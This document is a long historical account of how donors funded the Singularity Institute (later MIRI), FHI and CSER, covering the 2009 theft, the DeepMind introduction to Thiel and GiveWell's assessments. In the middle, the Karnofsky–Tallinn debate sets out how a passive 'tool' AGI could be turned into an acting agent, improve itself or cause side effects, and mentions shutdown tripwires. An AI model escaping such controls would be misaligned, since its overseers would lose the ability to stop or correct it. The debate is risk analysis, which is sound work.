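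The grant was hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's 2001 argument against open-source AI and Emerson's 2004 promise to start no dangerous project without proof of a good result. OpenCog had no such proof, and Goertzel did not accept the institute's argument that Friendly AI was necessary. The most likely explanation is that nobody expected OpenCog to become advanced enough to be dangerous, though its stated goal was general intelligence.

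Accounts of the arrangement differ. Goertzel described an invitation to develop a separate AGI research program that would complement Yudkowsky's, and acknowledged that the two had not worked closely together. Someone on the institute's side later played this down, commenting that Goertzel had never drawn a salary and that Emerson had simply thought it a good idea to fund one of his projects. Goertzel's title, director of research, suggests a larger role than that. After Emerson left in early 2009, the institute gave OpenCog less attention under Vassar, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

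### The theft

In November 2009 Amy Willey, who had started as an intern two months earlier, discovered that someone had been stealing from the institute. The institute reported a loss of $118,803 for the year. Willey later told Karnofsky that its gross receipts for 2009 were $631,794, so the theft took 19 percent of the year's income. The stolen money would have paid Yudkowsky's salary for almost a year and a half, and it was nearly as much as Thiel's recorded gifts for 2007.

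Sources differ on who took the money. The institute blamed "a contractor" in its disclosure, while Timelines attributes the theft to two former employees. The institute pressed criminal charges instead of suing, partly to deter others, and sought to recover the money. It hired Willey as chief compliance officer in December and promoted her to chief operating officer the following April. Board members gained online access to the bank accounts and began reviewing transactions at their monthly meetings.

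The institute should have had these basic precautions earlier. Its budget had grown roughly tenfold since the early 2000s, when its main expense was paying one man, and its controls had not kept up. When *SIAI—An Examination* appeared in 2011, one commenter called it embarrassing that an organization devoted to reducing risks to humanity had fallen victim to such a mundane one, and asked for the police report. Another thought that an organization that might one day hold dangerous code should worry about any theft. A third replied that the AI research was separate from the rest of the operation and that Yudkowsky was more often accused of being too secretive.

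The episode gave donors a reason to ask for better accounts, but the institute survived without cutting its program. It took in more than it spent every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008, when it was using up the surplus from 2007. Willey expected receipts to be higher again in 2010.

### The introduction to DeepMind

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were starting DeepMind, a London company that intended to build AGI. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at that year's Summit, in San Francisco on August 14 and 15. The institute's Canadian branch had already awarded Legg a $10,000 prize for his work on machine superintelligence. Hassabis and Legg also wanted to meet Thiel, and Yudkowsky introduced them at a gathering at Thiel's house.

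By Hassabis's account, he expected to have only about a minute of Thiel's attention. He had been a chess prodigy and knew that Thiel played, so he talked about chess instead of the company. He remarked that the game is interesting largely because of the tension between the bishop and the knight, which are worth about the same but move very differently. Thiel invited the founders back to present their plan and invested $2.25 million, nearly 40 percent more than MIRI records receiving from him in total.

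Hagey argues that the introduction helped start the race to build AGI. Thiel's investment got DeepMind started, and Google bought the company in January 2014. Musk, who distrusted Google's control of DeepMind, joined Altman and others in founding OpenAI as a rival in December 2015. By this account, the institute that had warned most insistently about AGI helped launch the first major company devoted to building it. WIRED's headline for its excerpt credited the relationship between Thiel and Yudkowsky with launching the AI revolution, which overstates the effect of a single investment.

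The strongest reason for doubt is that Hassabis was an unusually good prospect for an investor. He had helped design a best-selling computer game as a teenager, founded a games studio, and then earned a doctorate in neuroscience. Other rich backers followed Thiel, including Musk, Tallinn and Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. Technology companies competed to hire teams like DeepMind's from 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests by wide margins. Google had also started its own large neural-network project in 2011, without any help from the Summit.

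DeepMind might not have reached its later backers on its own, however. Tallinn had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's writing, and Musk knew Thiel from PayPal. In 2010 few investors took AGI seriously. Legg later said that DeepMind needed someone to whom a few million dollars did not matter much, who liked very ambitious projects, and who was contrarian enough to ignore the professors who would advise against investing. Thiel, a host of the Summit, was one of the few people who fitted that description.

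Altman took the same view as Hagey in February 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and cited Yudkowsky's help with DeepMind's funding as one reason. Altman was needling a critic of his company and had an interest in the claim. DeepMind would most plausibly have found money without the Summit, but a year or two later. Even that delay would have mattered, because in its first three years the company developed programs that taught themselves to play Atari video games, and that work persuaded Google to buy it.

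## 2010–2012: Jaan Tallinn gives and GiveWell declines to recommend

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, was one of the founding engineers of Skype, the internet calling service. He learned about AI risk from essays Yudkowsky had published on *Overcoming Bias*, and Good's idea of an intelligence explosion persuaded him. After finishing the essays, he emailed Yudkowsky, agreed that preparing for an intelligence explosion was among humanity's most important tasks, and offered to help.

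According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn met Yudkowsky soon after the email, while in the Bay Area on other business. They talked for four hours at a Panera Bread in Millbrae. Yudkowsky remembered him as one of the rare people who understood the details. Tallinn then wrote the Singularity Institute a check for $5,000, and he eventually gave it about $1.6 million.

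In February 2011 the institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had also spent several days asking people around the Bay Area for a good rebuttal to the argument and had not found one. The staff had an interest in telling the story this way, and they did not name the people he asked. Skeptics were easy to find in California, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009, so he may well have met people who disagreed with the institute but had never worked out their reasons in detail.

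Tallinn later explained that he checked an argument for bugs, as he would a program, and if he found none he gave the conclusion some probability. This made him willing to listen to people without credentials, who included most advocates of Friendly AI. As a rule, he gave a small sum to capable people who shared his aims, and more if they lasted and became productive.

### The Tallinn–Evans challenge

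On December 21, 2010, the institute announced that Tallinn and Edwin Evans would match every gift it received by January 20, up to a total of $125,000. Evans, a donor since at least 2004, now ran Quinly, a startup that made mobile apps.

MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) was aimed at people interested in "optimal philanthropy", meaning giving that does the most expected good per dollar. GiveWell's readers had a similar interest, and some were already asking Karnofsky about the institute. As evidence of progress, the institute cited a first draft of Yudkowsky's book on rationality, more than a dozen conference presentations in 2010, and a Summit that drew over 600 people.

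Tallinn contributed a statement of his reasons. He wrote that people dominate the planet because they are its most intelligent species, that they will hand that position to machines this century, and that they will have one chance to get the transition right. He thought the organization worth following "across 10 time zones" because he had found none in his part of the world that took the problem as seriously.

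Donors met the target within the 30 days allowed, according to MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011). The larger challenge of 2007 had apparently fallen short. The $250,000 raised was about half of a year's budget. It is unclear how Tallinn and Evans divided their share, but if they split it equally, Tallinn paid $62,500, more than twelve times his first check.

### The call of May 2011

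Karnofsky had told the institute in February that patents, commercially viable inventions or more relevant publications would impress him. He reasoned that people with rare insight into AI should be able to build something like a better translation program along the way. The staff worried that a discovery useful for AGI in general might help somebody build a dangerous one. They also pointed out that Flare might have become an impressive product if Yudkowsky had not decided it was the wrong problem. Karnofsky said he would wait for such achievements, but that a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind.

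Karnofsky and Tallinn held a call on May 10, 2011, joined by Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic a decade later. Karnofsky and Tallinn then argued by email until June 24 and agreed to publish the emails with an edited transcript of the call (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

Tallinn said he had limited knowledge of the institute's output. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI, since the AI developers he talked to were often unaware of it. He would also have liked to see practical tools, such as a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that would shut an AGI down if its behavior departed from what its makers expected. He thought the institute had enough money for its current work, though a fundraising drive in his name had taken place only four months earlier. With more money, he thought, it should look for ways to scale up the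 search for answers.

Karnofsky thought that building such tools in 2011 was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn accepted that the timing might be poor, but he put the probability that people would die in an AGI disaster in double digits. He compared his position to that of a patient with a terminal disease, for whom an early and uncertain treatment is better than none. When Karnofsky suggested that the institute should produce something it could sell, Tallinn replied that this would be like demanding that a cure for the disease also have some other use.

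Amodei understood the case for being careful about dangerous possibilities, but he found the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that he thought they would most likely not apply to whatever happened. When Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that this assumed too much knowledge. There might be no bomb, or it might look different from what they imagined, and the steps they associated with defusing it might set it off. Karnofsky added that people could know so little about bombs that their ideas would not help the bomb squad, in which case they should work on something else.

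Tallinn thought the burden of proof lay with the doubters. Human intelligence had transformed the planet in about 100,000 years, and he could not imagine the world staying much the same once machines were as far above people as people are above insects. This is a good reason to expect AGI to matter, but it does not answer Amodei's objection that perhaps nobody in 2011 had the right concepts to prepare for it.

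Amodei also thought Google, Facebook or a similar company might change how everyone thinks about intelligent systems within a few years. Tallinn thought neuroscientists and AGI startups were more likely to do this, with Google a possible exception. Both were partly right, since Google and DeepMind, a startup Tallinn invested in, were early to work on neural networks.

Karnofsky's last worry was that the team seemed to have few technical credentials. Tallinn replied that, as someone who had programmed for most of his life and had dealt with the staff, he could vouch that they were very intelligent and knew the problems well. He knew of only two to five safety-conscious research groups in the world, depending on how one counted, and wanted many more.

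### An AI that works like Google Maps

The emails were mostly about whether an AGI would have to act in the world. In the institute's scenario, a machine pursues a goal. Karnofsky asked why a machine that could calculate the consequences of different actions could not just report them.

Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which compares the routes to a user's destination and displays the best one. The user can then change the request or ignore the advice, and the program never drives the car. In an email of May 18, he sketched an AGI of this kind as a few lines of code. The program would predict the outcome of each possible action from a fixed set of data, score that outcome by how well it matched what the user wanted, and show the user the action with the highest score. Only the prediction step went beyond what people and computers could already do, and Karnofsky imagined it as the human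 method of prediction running on far better hardware. He saw nothing in the program that would lead it to seize resources or rewrite itself.

Tallinn's main reply was that such a system would not stay passive for long. Anyone could add a short "master" program that repeatedly asked the predictor for the best next step and carried it out. He imagined one that asked which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The system's owners would also be tempted to ask it how to improve its own code, since software teams always want more programming talent, and competition between groups would add to the temptation.

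Tallinn did not trust the prediction step either. He wanted to know what would guarantee that the computation had no harmful side effects if someone asked the system a very hard question, such as whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. He thought Karnofsky had put all the difficult problems into a single function and then assumed that the function was safe.

Karnofsky agreed that the machine would be enormously dangerous, but mainly because of its users. A greedy or malicious owner could use it to design superweapons and take over the world, and would have no interest in a theory of Friendliness. A well-meaning owner who accepted checks on his power would not need one. Karnofsky also thought people would be reluctant to let a system modify itself if they knew this was unsafe, especially since a system clever enough to do it well would already be extremely useful.

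Karnofsky at first doubted that the machine could easily improve itself, reasoning that evolution had shaped human prediction through millions of years of real-world trial and error, which a computer could not repeat. Tallinn answered that evolution had worked with poor materials and had selected for the survival of genes, not for clear thinking, and that a mind unlike ours would probably find easy improvements. Karnofsky conceded that this was a substantial possibility.

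The two men disagreed less about timing. Tallinn saw at least a 10 percent chance of AGI within two decades, and Karnofsky did not think that unreasonable. But Karnofsky expected many powerful specialized systems to come first. He argued that a superhuman AI that did only philosophy might quickly reproduce all of the institute's work and go far beyond it. Tallinn objected that one could not simply assume such a system would appear in time.

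By the end, Tallinn and Karnofsky each thought the other's case depended on too many assumptions. Tallinn summarized Karnofsky's position as a belief that the first AGI would be like Google Maps, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI. He thought Karnofsky was at least 99 percent sure of all this, while his own estimate was below 10 percent and probably below 1 percent. Karnofsky said this was close to his main intuitions but not exactly his position. He thought the most likely outcome was that specialized AI would make the institute's work obsolete, and another strong possibility was that the whole discussion would look silly in 50 years.

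Karnofsky concluded that they differed over philosophy and over how people would behave, and hardly at all over computer science. Some readers on LessWrong disagreed. In the discussion under *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, one commenter argued that an AI choosing between possible answers must predict the consequences of giving each one, and would therefore be an agent, choosing its own actions by their consequences. This objection applies to a system that scores its own answers, but it applies less to the program Karnofsky had sketched, which scores only the user's actions. Another commenter found flaws in Karnofsky's reasoning about AI but thought he had strong points elsewhere, including that the people who eventually built AGI might ignore the institute's theory.

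### Karnofsky's post of May 2012

Tallinn had to satisfy only himself, so an argument he could find no flaw in was enough. Karnofsky was advising strangers who relied on GiveWell to check charities for them. He needed reasons he could show them, and a record of results was the kind of evidence GiveWell knew how to use.

Until 2011, GiveWell focused on areas such as international aid and could say that the institute was outside its scope. It dropped that limit that September, when it announced GiveWell Labs, a project open to any kind of giving. Readers kept asking about the institute, and in May 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend it. He posted the article only on LessWrong, where he expected interested people to see it. He took sole responsibility for the arguments, though the decision was GiveWell's.

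He thought that, given the institute's finances, withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating, although he accepted that the case for giving it some funding was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor can recommend grants later.

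Karnofsky's sharpest argument was that the institute's plan would be dangerous even if it went well. Even if its staff wrote a proof that their AGI's goals were Friendly, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked it, he thought switching the machine on would carry a more than 90 percent chance of disaster, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He cited a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who pointed out that even after decades of practice, cryptographers still published proofs of security that later turned out to be wrong.

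He had also generalized the Google Maps idea into a distinction between a "tool", which displays its conclusions, and an "agent", which acts on them. Practically all existing software could run as a tool, so he thought people should picture AGI as a tool by default. The institute had published almost nothing about tool AGI. If tools were safer, encouraging people to build agents, even Friendly ones, would increase the danger.

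Karnofsky did not expect the institute to do that much harm, however. He thought it more than 90 percent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would come to seem meaningless or unimportant, in which case the work would have no effect.

The rest of the post was about the organization. Its staff had written an enormous amount without clearly answering Karnofsky's basic objections, which he took as a bad sign in a group that wanted to raise awareness. He doubted that Thiel and Kurzweil, its famous supporters, shared its views. In their talks at the Summit, Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think safety came from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky suspected they might be supporting the Summit, or ambitious technology in general, more than Friendliness theory.

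He also complained that the staff and supporters seemed to think themselves unusually rational without the achievements to show it. He had read and enjoyed most of the Sequences, but he compared them to good essays on basketball, which do not prove that the author can play. The staff spent much of their time on blog posts, rationality training and popular books. He was troubled by the 2009 theft and the lack of a satisfactory public account of it.

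Many supporters answered such criticism by saying that, with humanity's future at stake, even a tiny chance of success justified a gift. Karnofsky considered this "Pascal's mugging", a term from Yudkowsky's circle for an argument in which a vast payoff makes up for a minute probability. The institute's staff had told him in 2011 that they rejected such arguments too, and they believed that the probability of a large effect was not tiny.

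Karnofsky had argued in 2011 that donors should heavily discount estimates of enormous benefits when the evidence for them was weak. Carl Shulman, who worked with the institute, replied that this would resolve Pascal's mugging only if one assumed in advance that enormous payoffs were almost impossible. Someone who assumed that could face a real opportunity of that size and no amount of evidence would convince them. Karnofsky said he had not committed to a particular assumption. His view was closer to the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he thought the institute could still produce such evidence. They left the disagreement unresolved.

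The post was friendly. Karnofsky admired the staff's sincerity, thought the new leadership was an improvement, and promised to read an official reply of up to 50,000 words. The people he thanked for comments on a draft included Amodei and Cari Tuna, who later became a main funder of Open Philanthropy.

### The institute's reply and its reforms

Luke Muehlhauser joined the institute as a research fellow in September 2011 and soon became its executive director. He read the post before publication and told Karnofsky that its complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky counted this significantly in the institute's favor.

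Muehlhauser summarized a separate reply by Yudkowsky about tools. Yudkowsky argued that an AGI that only gave advice would still need to model the world and identify what its user wanted, and errors in either could cause havoc. Its designers would therefore need the same expertise the institute was trying to gather. Even if most developers chose tools, somebody would eventually build an agent because agents would be more powerful. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator gave the practical example that he routinely wrote programs to answer a question and, once they did so reliably, let them act with as little human input as possible.

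Muehlhauser also argued that the case for the institute depended on less than Karnofsky supposed. It assumed that machines would eventually perform most tasks, that they would not necessarily do things people liked, and that research could improve the odds of a good outcome, but it did not require an AI to improve itself very quickly. This was more cautious than the institute's argument to donors as recently as the Tallinn–Evans challenge, which had led with the intelligence explosion.

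He conceded that the institute's leaders had often run it irrationally and had never tried very hard to win endorsements. He said they had spent most of their time building a movement because they lacked the money and the exceptional mathematicians for a Friendly AI team. He wrote that two former employees had committed the theft, and that in 2012 the institute won judgments requiring both to repay everything. It had recovered several thousand dollars so far.

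He did not accept Karnofsky's advice to hold money back, partly because the charity that runs a donor-advised fund is not legally bound to follow the donor's wishes. More importantly, he thought improving the institute would be easier than starting again, because it already had supporters, skilled people and experience.

A weaker criticism of GiveWell came from Louie Helm, the institute's director of development, who complained that Karnofsky had spoken to one uninformed employee, Jasen Murray, and passed this off as an interview with the institute. Helm believed that Karnofsky had picked Murray because both came from New York, and that none of the institute's leaders had seen the notes. Karnofsky replied that he had written to Michael Vassar, then the president, who arranged the meeting with Murray. Another associate of the institute and a donor also attended, and both Vassar and Amy Willey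 sent corrections before publication. Helm thanked him and said he had not known any of this. The exchange makes GiveWell look fairly careful and the institute poorly informed about its own dealings with a major critic.

The reforms had begun before the post. The institute consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly. It set up a donor database, published a strategic plan and started publishing monthly progress reports. When Muehlhauser called the institute's advisors, most told him that nobody there had asked for their advice before. Much of what he did came from standard handbooks, including *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*.

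The Singularity Institute also narrowed its work, which partly addressed the complaint that its activities had little to do with its goals. It spun off its rationality training as the Center for Applied Rationality. In December 2012, the institute sold the Summit and put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team.

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser disagreed about how much donors had to do with the improvement. Muehlhauser pointed out that many of the changes cost less than the institute had spent on Goertzel's AGI project or on apartments for visiting fellows. Yudkowsky answered that he had known he could not run the organization himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded. He wrote that the institute lasted long enough to find Muehlhauser only because money kept coming in anyway, enough that it could risk paying him before anyone knew he would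 be its director.

Yudkowsky's account is plausible. Thiel, Tallinn, Evans and the other donors kept a badly run organization alive until it found a competent manager, but for years they also gave it little reason to look for one. If they had followed Karnofsky's advice a few years earlier, the institute might have reformed sooner, or it might have closed.

### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

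Karnofsky reconsidered much of this over the next three years, and described the change in 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had never thought the idea of dangerous AI absurd. Before 2012, he was influenced most by how few qualified people endorsed the institute. He assumed that an important subject would have experts, and that these experts had strong objections they were not bothering to state. His best guess was that the objections had something to do with tools and agents.

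Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger or afraid of looking unserious, and did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) influenced him more. He had skimmed it before publication, thought it a clearer statement of what the institute had been arguing for years, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that the problem was real, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. He saw no AI researcher make his own argument about tools. Reports from a January 2015 conference persuaded him that there were no hidden objections.

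He also became less confident that tools would come first. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, looked like it might make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, made it very hard to see how a program reached its conclusions, and this undermined his expectation that people could inspect an AGI's reasoning. He did not give up on tools, but he saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

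He concluded that AI risk had no established field of experts. It combined technical and social questions that didn't belong to any branch of computer science, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. From then on he would be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsement as evidence against an idea.

Tallinn, in a few days in the Bay Area, and Karnofsky, in a much longer inquiry, therefore both found many doubters and few worked-out rebuttals. In 2011 they had interpreted the lack of rebuttals in opposite ways. Tallinn's approach was quicker and, by Karnofsky's later judgment, closer to the truth. It is also a risky way to spend money, since an argument can go unrefuted merely because no qualified person has bothered with it, and a donor who is good at following arguments may be easily misled by them. Karnofsky's approach protected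 GiveWell's readers from that mistake but worked badly on a question that had no experts.

Karnofsky acknowledged that his social circle had played a part in his change of view, though he thought it a minor one. By 2016 he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, formerly of FHI. He retracted more of what he had said about AI risk than of what he had said about MIRI. He credited MIRI with improving its operations and focus since 2012, which implies that he still thought both had needed improvement.

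By early 2015, four years after the Tallinn–Evans challenge, he had accepted that the risk was real. But he now worried that the cause might no longer need him, given the success of Bostrom's book and a large gift from Elon Musk.

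## 2005–2014: Private gifts to the university centres at Oxford and Cambridge

When Karnofsky declined to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012, FHI had been working on some of the same questions at Oxford for more than six years. The two organizations were about the same size. FHI had a budget of roughly $700,000 in the academic year 2008–09, and the Singularity Institute took in about $630,000 in 2009. FHI had also begun with a wealthy donor's money, but he gave it to the university, which decided how much of it FHI received.

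### James Martin's gift

James Martin made his fortune in information technology, wrote more than 100 books, and lived on a private island in Bermuda. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, according to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025). The money created the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, which funded research institutes on the major problems of the century. The Institute for the Future, a think tank, put the school's income from Martin at £3 million a year, about what a £70 million endowment would yield.

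Bostrom was then a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. He heard about the planned gift from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's fundraising office. FHI's staff later told a story in which Bostrom sat next to Martin at a dinner and won him over, but Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point.

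The first grant was enough to employ a few people for three years. The school extended it several times, and by 2012 FHI had received £1.3 million, or less than 2 percent of Martin's original gift. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, thought Martin's role was hard to overstate. Martin also spoke up for FHI when he visited Oxford, which probably mattered in a university where the subject had no standing.

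Martin was a less direct patron than Thiel or Tallinn, because he funded the school and the school chose the institutes. According to the Oxford Martin School, he offered in March 2009 to match up to $50 million in new gifts, and 30 donors gave within the year, bringing the total to $100 million. FHI won a second large grant from the school in 2011, part of which may have come from other donors.

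The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of the school's support, while its *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015. The second grant probably explains the difference, since it went to a separate program on the effects of future technology, which Bostrom also directed, in the same offices and with many of the same people.

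### Research grants and other donors

FHI's main sources of money before 2016 appear in a footnote to its final report, Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*.

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, future technology program | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| One private donor, for the same program | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
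| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |

Sandberg summarized this as 60 percent from the Martin School, 20 percent from Amlin and 20 percent from private donors. The £225,000 may be part of the £760,000, but the percentages are about the same either way. They exclude competitive research grants, including a European Union grant that paid for FHI's first major project, on the ethics of improving human abilities, so the true private share was somewhat lower.

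The gifts were also uneven. Donors gave FHI about £231,000 in 2008–09, half its budget, according to the annual report that David Althaus, a LessWrong reader, quoted in the discussion under Kaj_Sotala's *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (2011). One unnamed philanthropist gave £161,308 of this, about a third of FHI's income. That was about $250,000, as much as Thiel gave the Singularity Institute in the year before Karnofsky's interview. If Sandberg's ten-year total for private individuals includes the 2008–09 gifts, that year accounts for 30 percent of it. It is unclear how much Tallinn gave FHI in this period, if anything, because FHI published most of its gifts without naming the donors.

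Bostrom agreed with Shulman that grants pulled FHI away from its own agenda. In a comment that Kaj_Sotala quoted, he wrote that FHI had to "chase academic funding pots", and he worried that private donors would hold the less relevant work against it. Some donors did notice such work. Althaus pointed out that a former FHI researcher had written about John Locke's answer to an old puzzle in the philosophy of perception, and he doubted that citation counts said much about FHI's work on existential risk.

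The Amlin grant was the best result of this compromise. Insurers relied on the same few catastrophe models, and Amlin wanted to know whether a shared error could make many of them fail at once. FHI produced a scoring system for this risk. Sandberg thought the work was useful and indirectly related to FHI's interests, but not a natural fit.

In April 2014 FHI's annual budget was still about £700,000 ($1.1 million), according to Beckstead's notes, *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (2014). Beckstead worked for FHI at the time and warned readers that he might be biased in its favor. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI day to day, told him that more than 80 percent of the money came from two large projects ending in August 2015 and April 2016. FHI had no guaranteed grants after that and about £100,000 in reserves and general funds.

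The largest named private donor was Alexander Tamas, an investor who paid for Daniel Dewey's AI safety fellowship. The centre had nine researchers, and Ó hÉigeartaigh said that only Dewey and Bostrom could work almost entirely on what they thought most important, while funders placed fairly substantial constraints on their colleagues.

Smaller gifts paid for things that grants didn't cover. In *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2012), Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that FHI was paying Sandberg and another researcher, Stuart Armstrong, from unassigned money until it could find grants for them. Academic funders were also unlikely to pay for public outreach. FHI awarded a couple of thesis prizes worth a few thousand pounds each, and it once flew in a journalist, who wrote about its work in *The Atlantic*. Gifts also saved time on grant applications, and a member of the Singularity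 Institute's staff thought the best use of extra money might be to spare Bostrom or Armstrong ten hours of that work.

### Tallinn's seed money in Cambridge

CSER, by contrast, had famous founders before it had money. Tallinn founded it with Huw Price, who held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge, and Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal. In their launch statement, which The Kurzweil Library reprinted as *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk*, they said they aimed to steer "a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" and reputation towards securing humanity's long-term future.

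CSER's launch in November 2012 attracted wide press coverage, but the centre had no offices, staff or long-term funding. Price approached FHI about applying for grants together, and in January 2013 they asked the European Research Council to fund a five-year program called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The economist Partha Dasgupta joined the bid, and Stephen Hawking and several other well-known academics joined CSER's advisory board. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* (2013), the bid passed two rounds but failed in the last.

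Tallinn gave £60,000, about $100,000, to keep CSER going in the meantime. At FHI's costs, this would not have paid for one researcher for a year, including travel, events and administrative help. The money paid for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, so that he could manage CSER and write grant applications while still employed at Oxford. It also covered some administrative support at Cambridge, a website, travel for the founders, and workshops, including two that Rees was organizing for senior scientists and policymakers. FHI used its share to hire part-time help for the work Ó hÉigeartaigh had put aside.

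In April 2014, 17 months after the launch, CSER still had no research program. Other supporters had added £24,000 by then, which let Ó hÉigeartaigh move to Cambridge for four days a week. Someone had also promised £50,000 a year for three years, but CSER needed another £20,000 a year, combined with the promised money, to fund a postdoctoral post. It was also preparing a £1.5 million application to a major foundation.

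Ó hÉigeartaigh expected small gifts to help CSER win large grants. One foundation that had shown interest typically paid half the cost of a project, so CSER could count private donations towards the other half. A donor who gave to CSER at this stage was therefore relying on its grant applications to succeed. Tallinn could have funded more research directly by giving the same sum to FHI or MIRI, but the Cambridge founders offered contacts in science and government that neither could easily match. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that they were already advising policymakers, though such influence is hard to check.

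### What a university name bought, and what it cost

Kaj_Sotala's 2011 comparison of FHI and the Singularity Institute prompted a long argument about which one a donor should prefer. Muehlhauser, a new Singularity Institute employee, thought they complemented each other. He said Oxford gave FHI credibility and access to funding, which led to peer-reviewed papers and books from a major academic press, while the Singularity Institute could do "weird things", such as publishing Yudkowsky's essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction, which drew in many new supporters. Another commenter thought FHI was well ahead by most obvious measures. Shulman replied that the latest New York Summit had drawn nearly a thousand people, including scientists and investors.

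Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the best evidence for the value of basing this work at a university. In 2009 he began a book about existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI grew into the book itself. He circulated an early manuscript at an FHI conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also spoke. Oxford University Press published the book in 2014. During those five years the Martin School's money helped pay for Bostrom's post, he had no duty to teach, and Ó hÉigeartaigh took on much of the management and the meetings with funders.

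Yudkowsky's donors had also given him years to write, so time alone does not explain the book's success. Bostrom's clearer writing, which had impressed Karnofsky, was part of the difference, and Oxford's name probably helped persuade people to consider the argument. FHI could host academic conferences, and Stuart Russell gave the keynote at one in September 2013. Ó hÉigeartaigh credited FHI's outreach with drawing Russell into the subject. The Singularity Institute had spent a decade trying to attract people like Russell, with little success.

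In 2014 a researcher at FHI cost about £55,000 ($90,000) a year for salary, pension, insurance, rent and an £8,000 fee for university services, or about £77,000 ($130,000) with travel, events and a share of administration. The Singularity Institute had paid Anna Salamon $36,000 in 2011, but that figure covers only her salary. Private money went further at Oxford than some public money, because the university usually waived its full overhead charge for posts that philanthropists funded.

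Hiring problems were harder to fix with money. FHI's appointment panels included outside faculty, who expected conventional academic records. Sandberg wrote that senior people from outside philosophy were nearly impossible to appoint. Yudkowsky, who had no degree, spoke at FHI's 2008 conference and wrote a chapter with Bostrom, but it is hard to imagine Oxford employing him. The university also made dismissal so difficult that FHI relied on two- or three-year contracts and renewed only about 30 percent of them. Shulman estimated in 2011 that FHI had to hire two or three people to find one as good as Sandberg or Toby Ord, a philosopher who later wrote a well-known book on existential risk.

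FHI was also short of money for hiring in these years. Around late 2012 it advertised one post and found four candidates it wanted to hire, but could afford only one.

FHI also gave donors less information about its spending than the Singularity Institute, whose tax forms were public. It wrote reports for its institutional funders, but they asked it not to keep the reports online, so it sent copies on request. But Oxford's spending controls were much stricter than those that had failed to prevent the theft at the Singularity Institute. One FHI administrator counted 308 emails to get one small grant released after both the funder and the university had approved it.

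### Why FHI closed

For its first decade, FHI could have used far more unrestricted money than it had. In 2015 its researchers won $1.8 million from FLI's first round of grants, including $1.5 million for research on AI strategy. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and promised up to £13.3 million in 2018, about three times as much as all the sources in the table above combined. Oxford University's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* reports that £6 million of this came up front and the rest depended on hiring. FHI grew to about 40 staff.

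In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, stopped it from hiring and raising funds, leaving much of the 2018 money unspent. Open Philanthropy still granted another $3.1 million for FHI's research scholars in 2021. FHI may have been able to accept it because the Faculty sometimes negotiated exceptions. Jan Kulveit, who ran a forecasting project at FHI during the first wave of Covid-19, told Ough that a philanthropic funder had offered money to expand the project, but that accepting it would have been too difficult for the university, partly because he wanted to hire outside programmers. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024.

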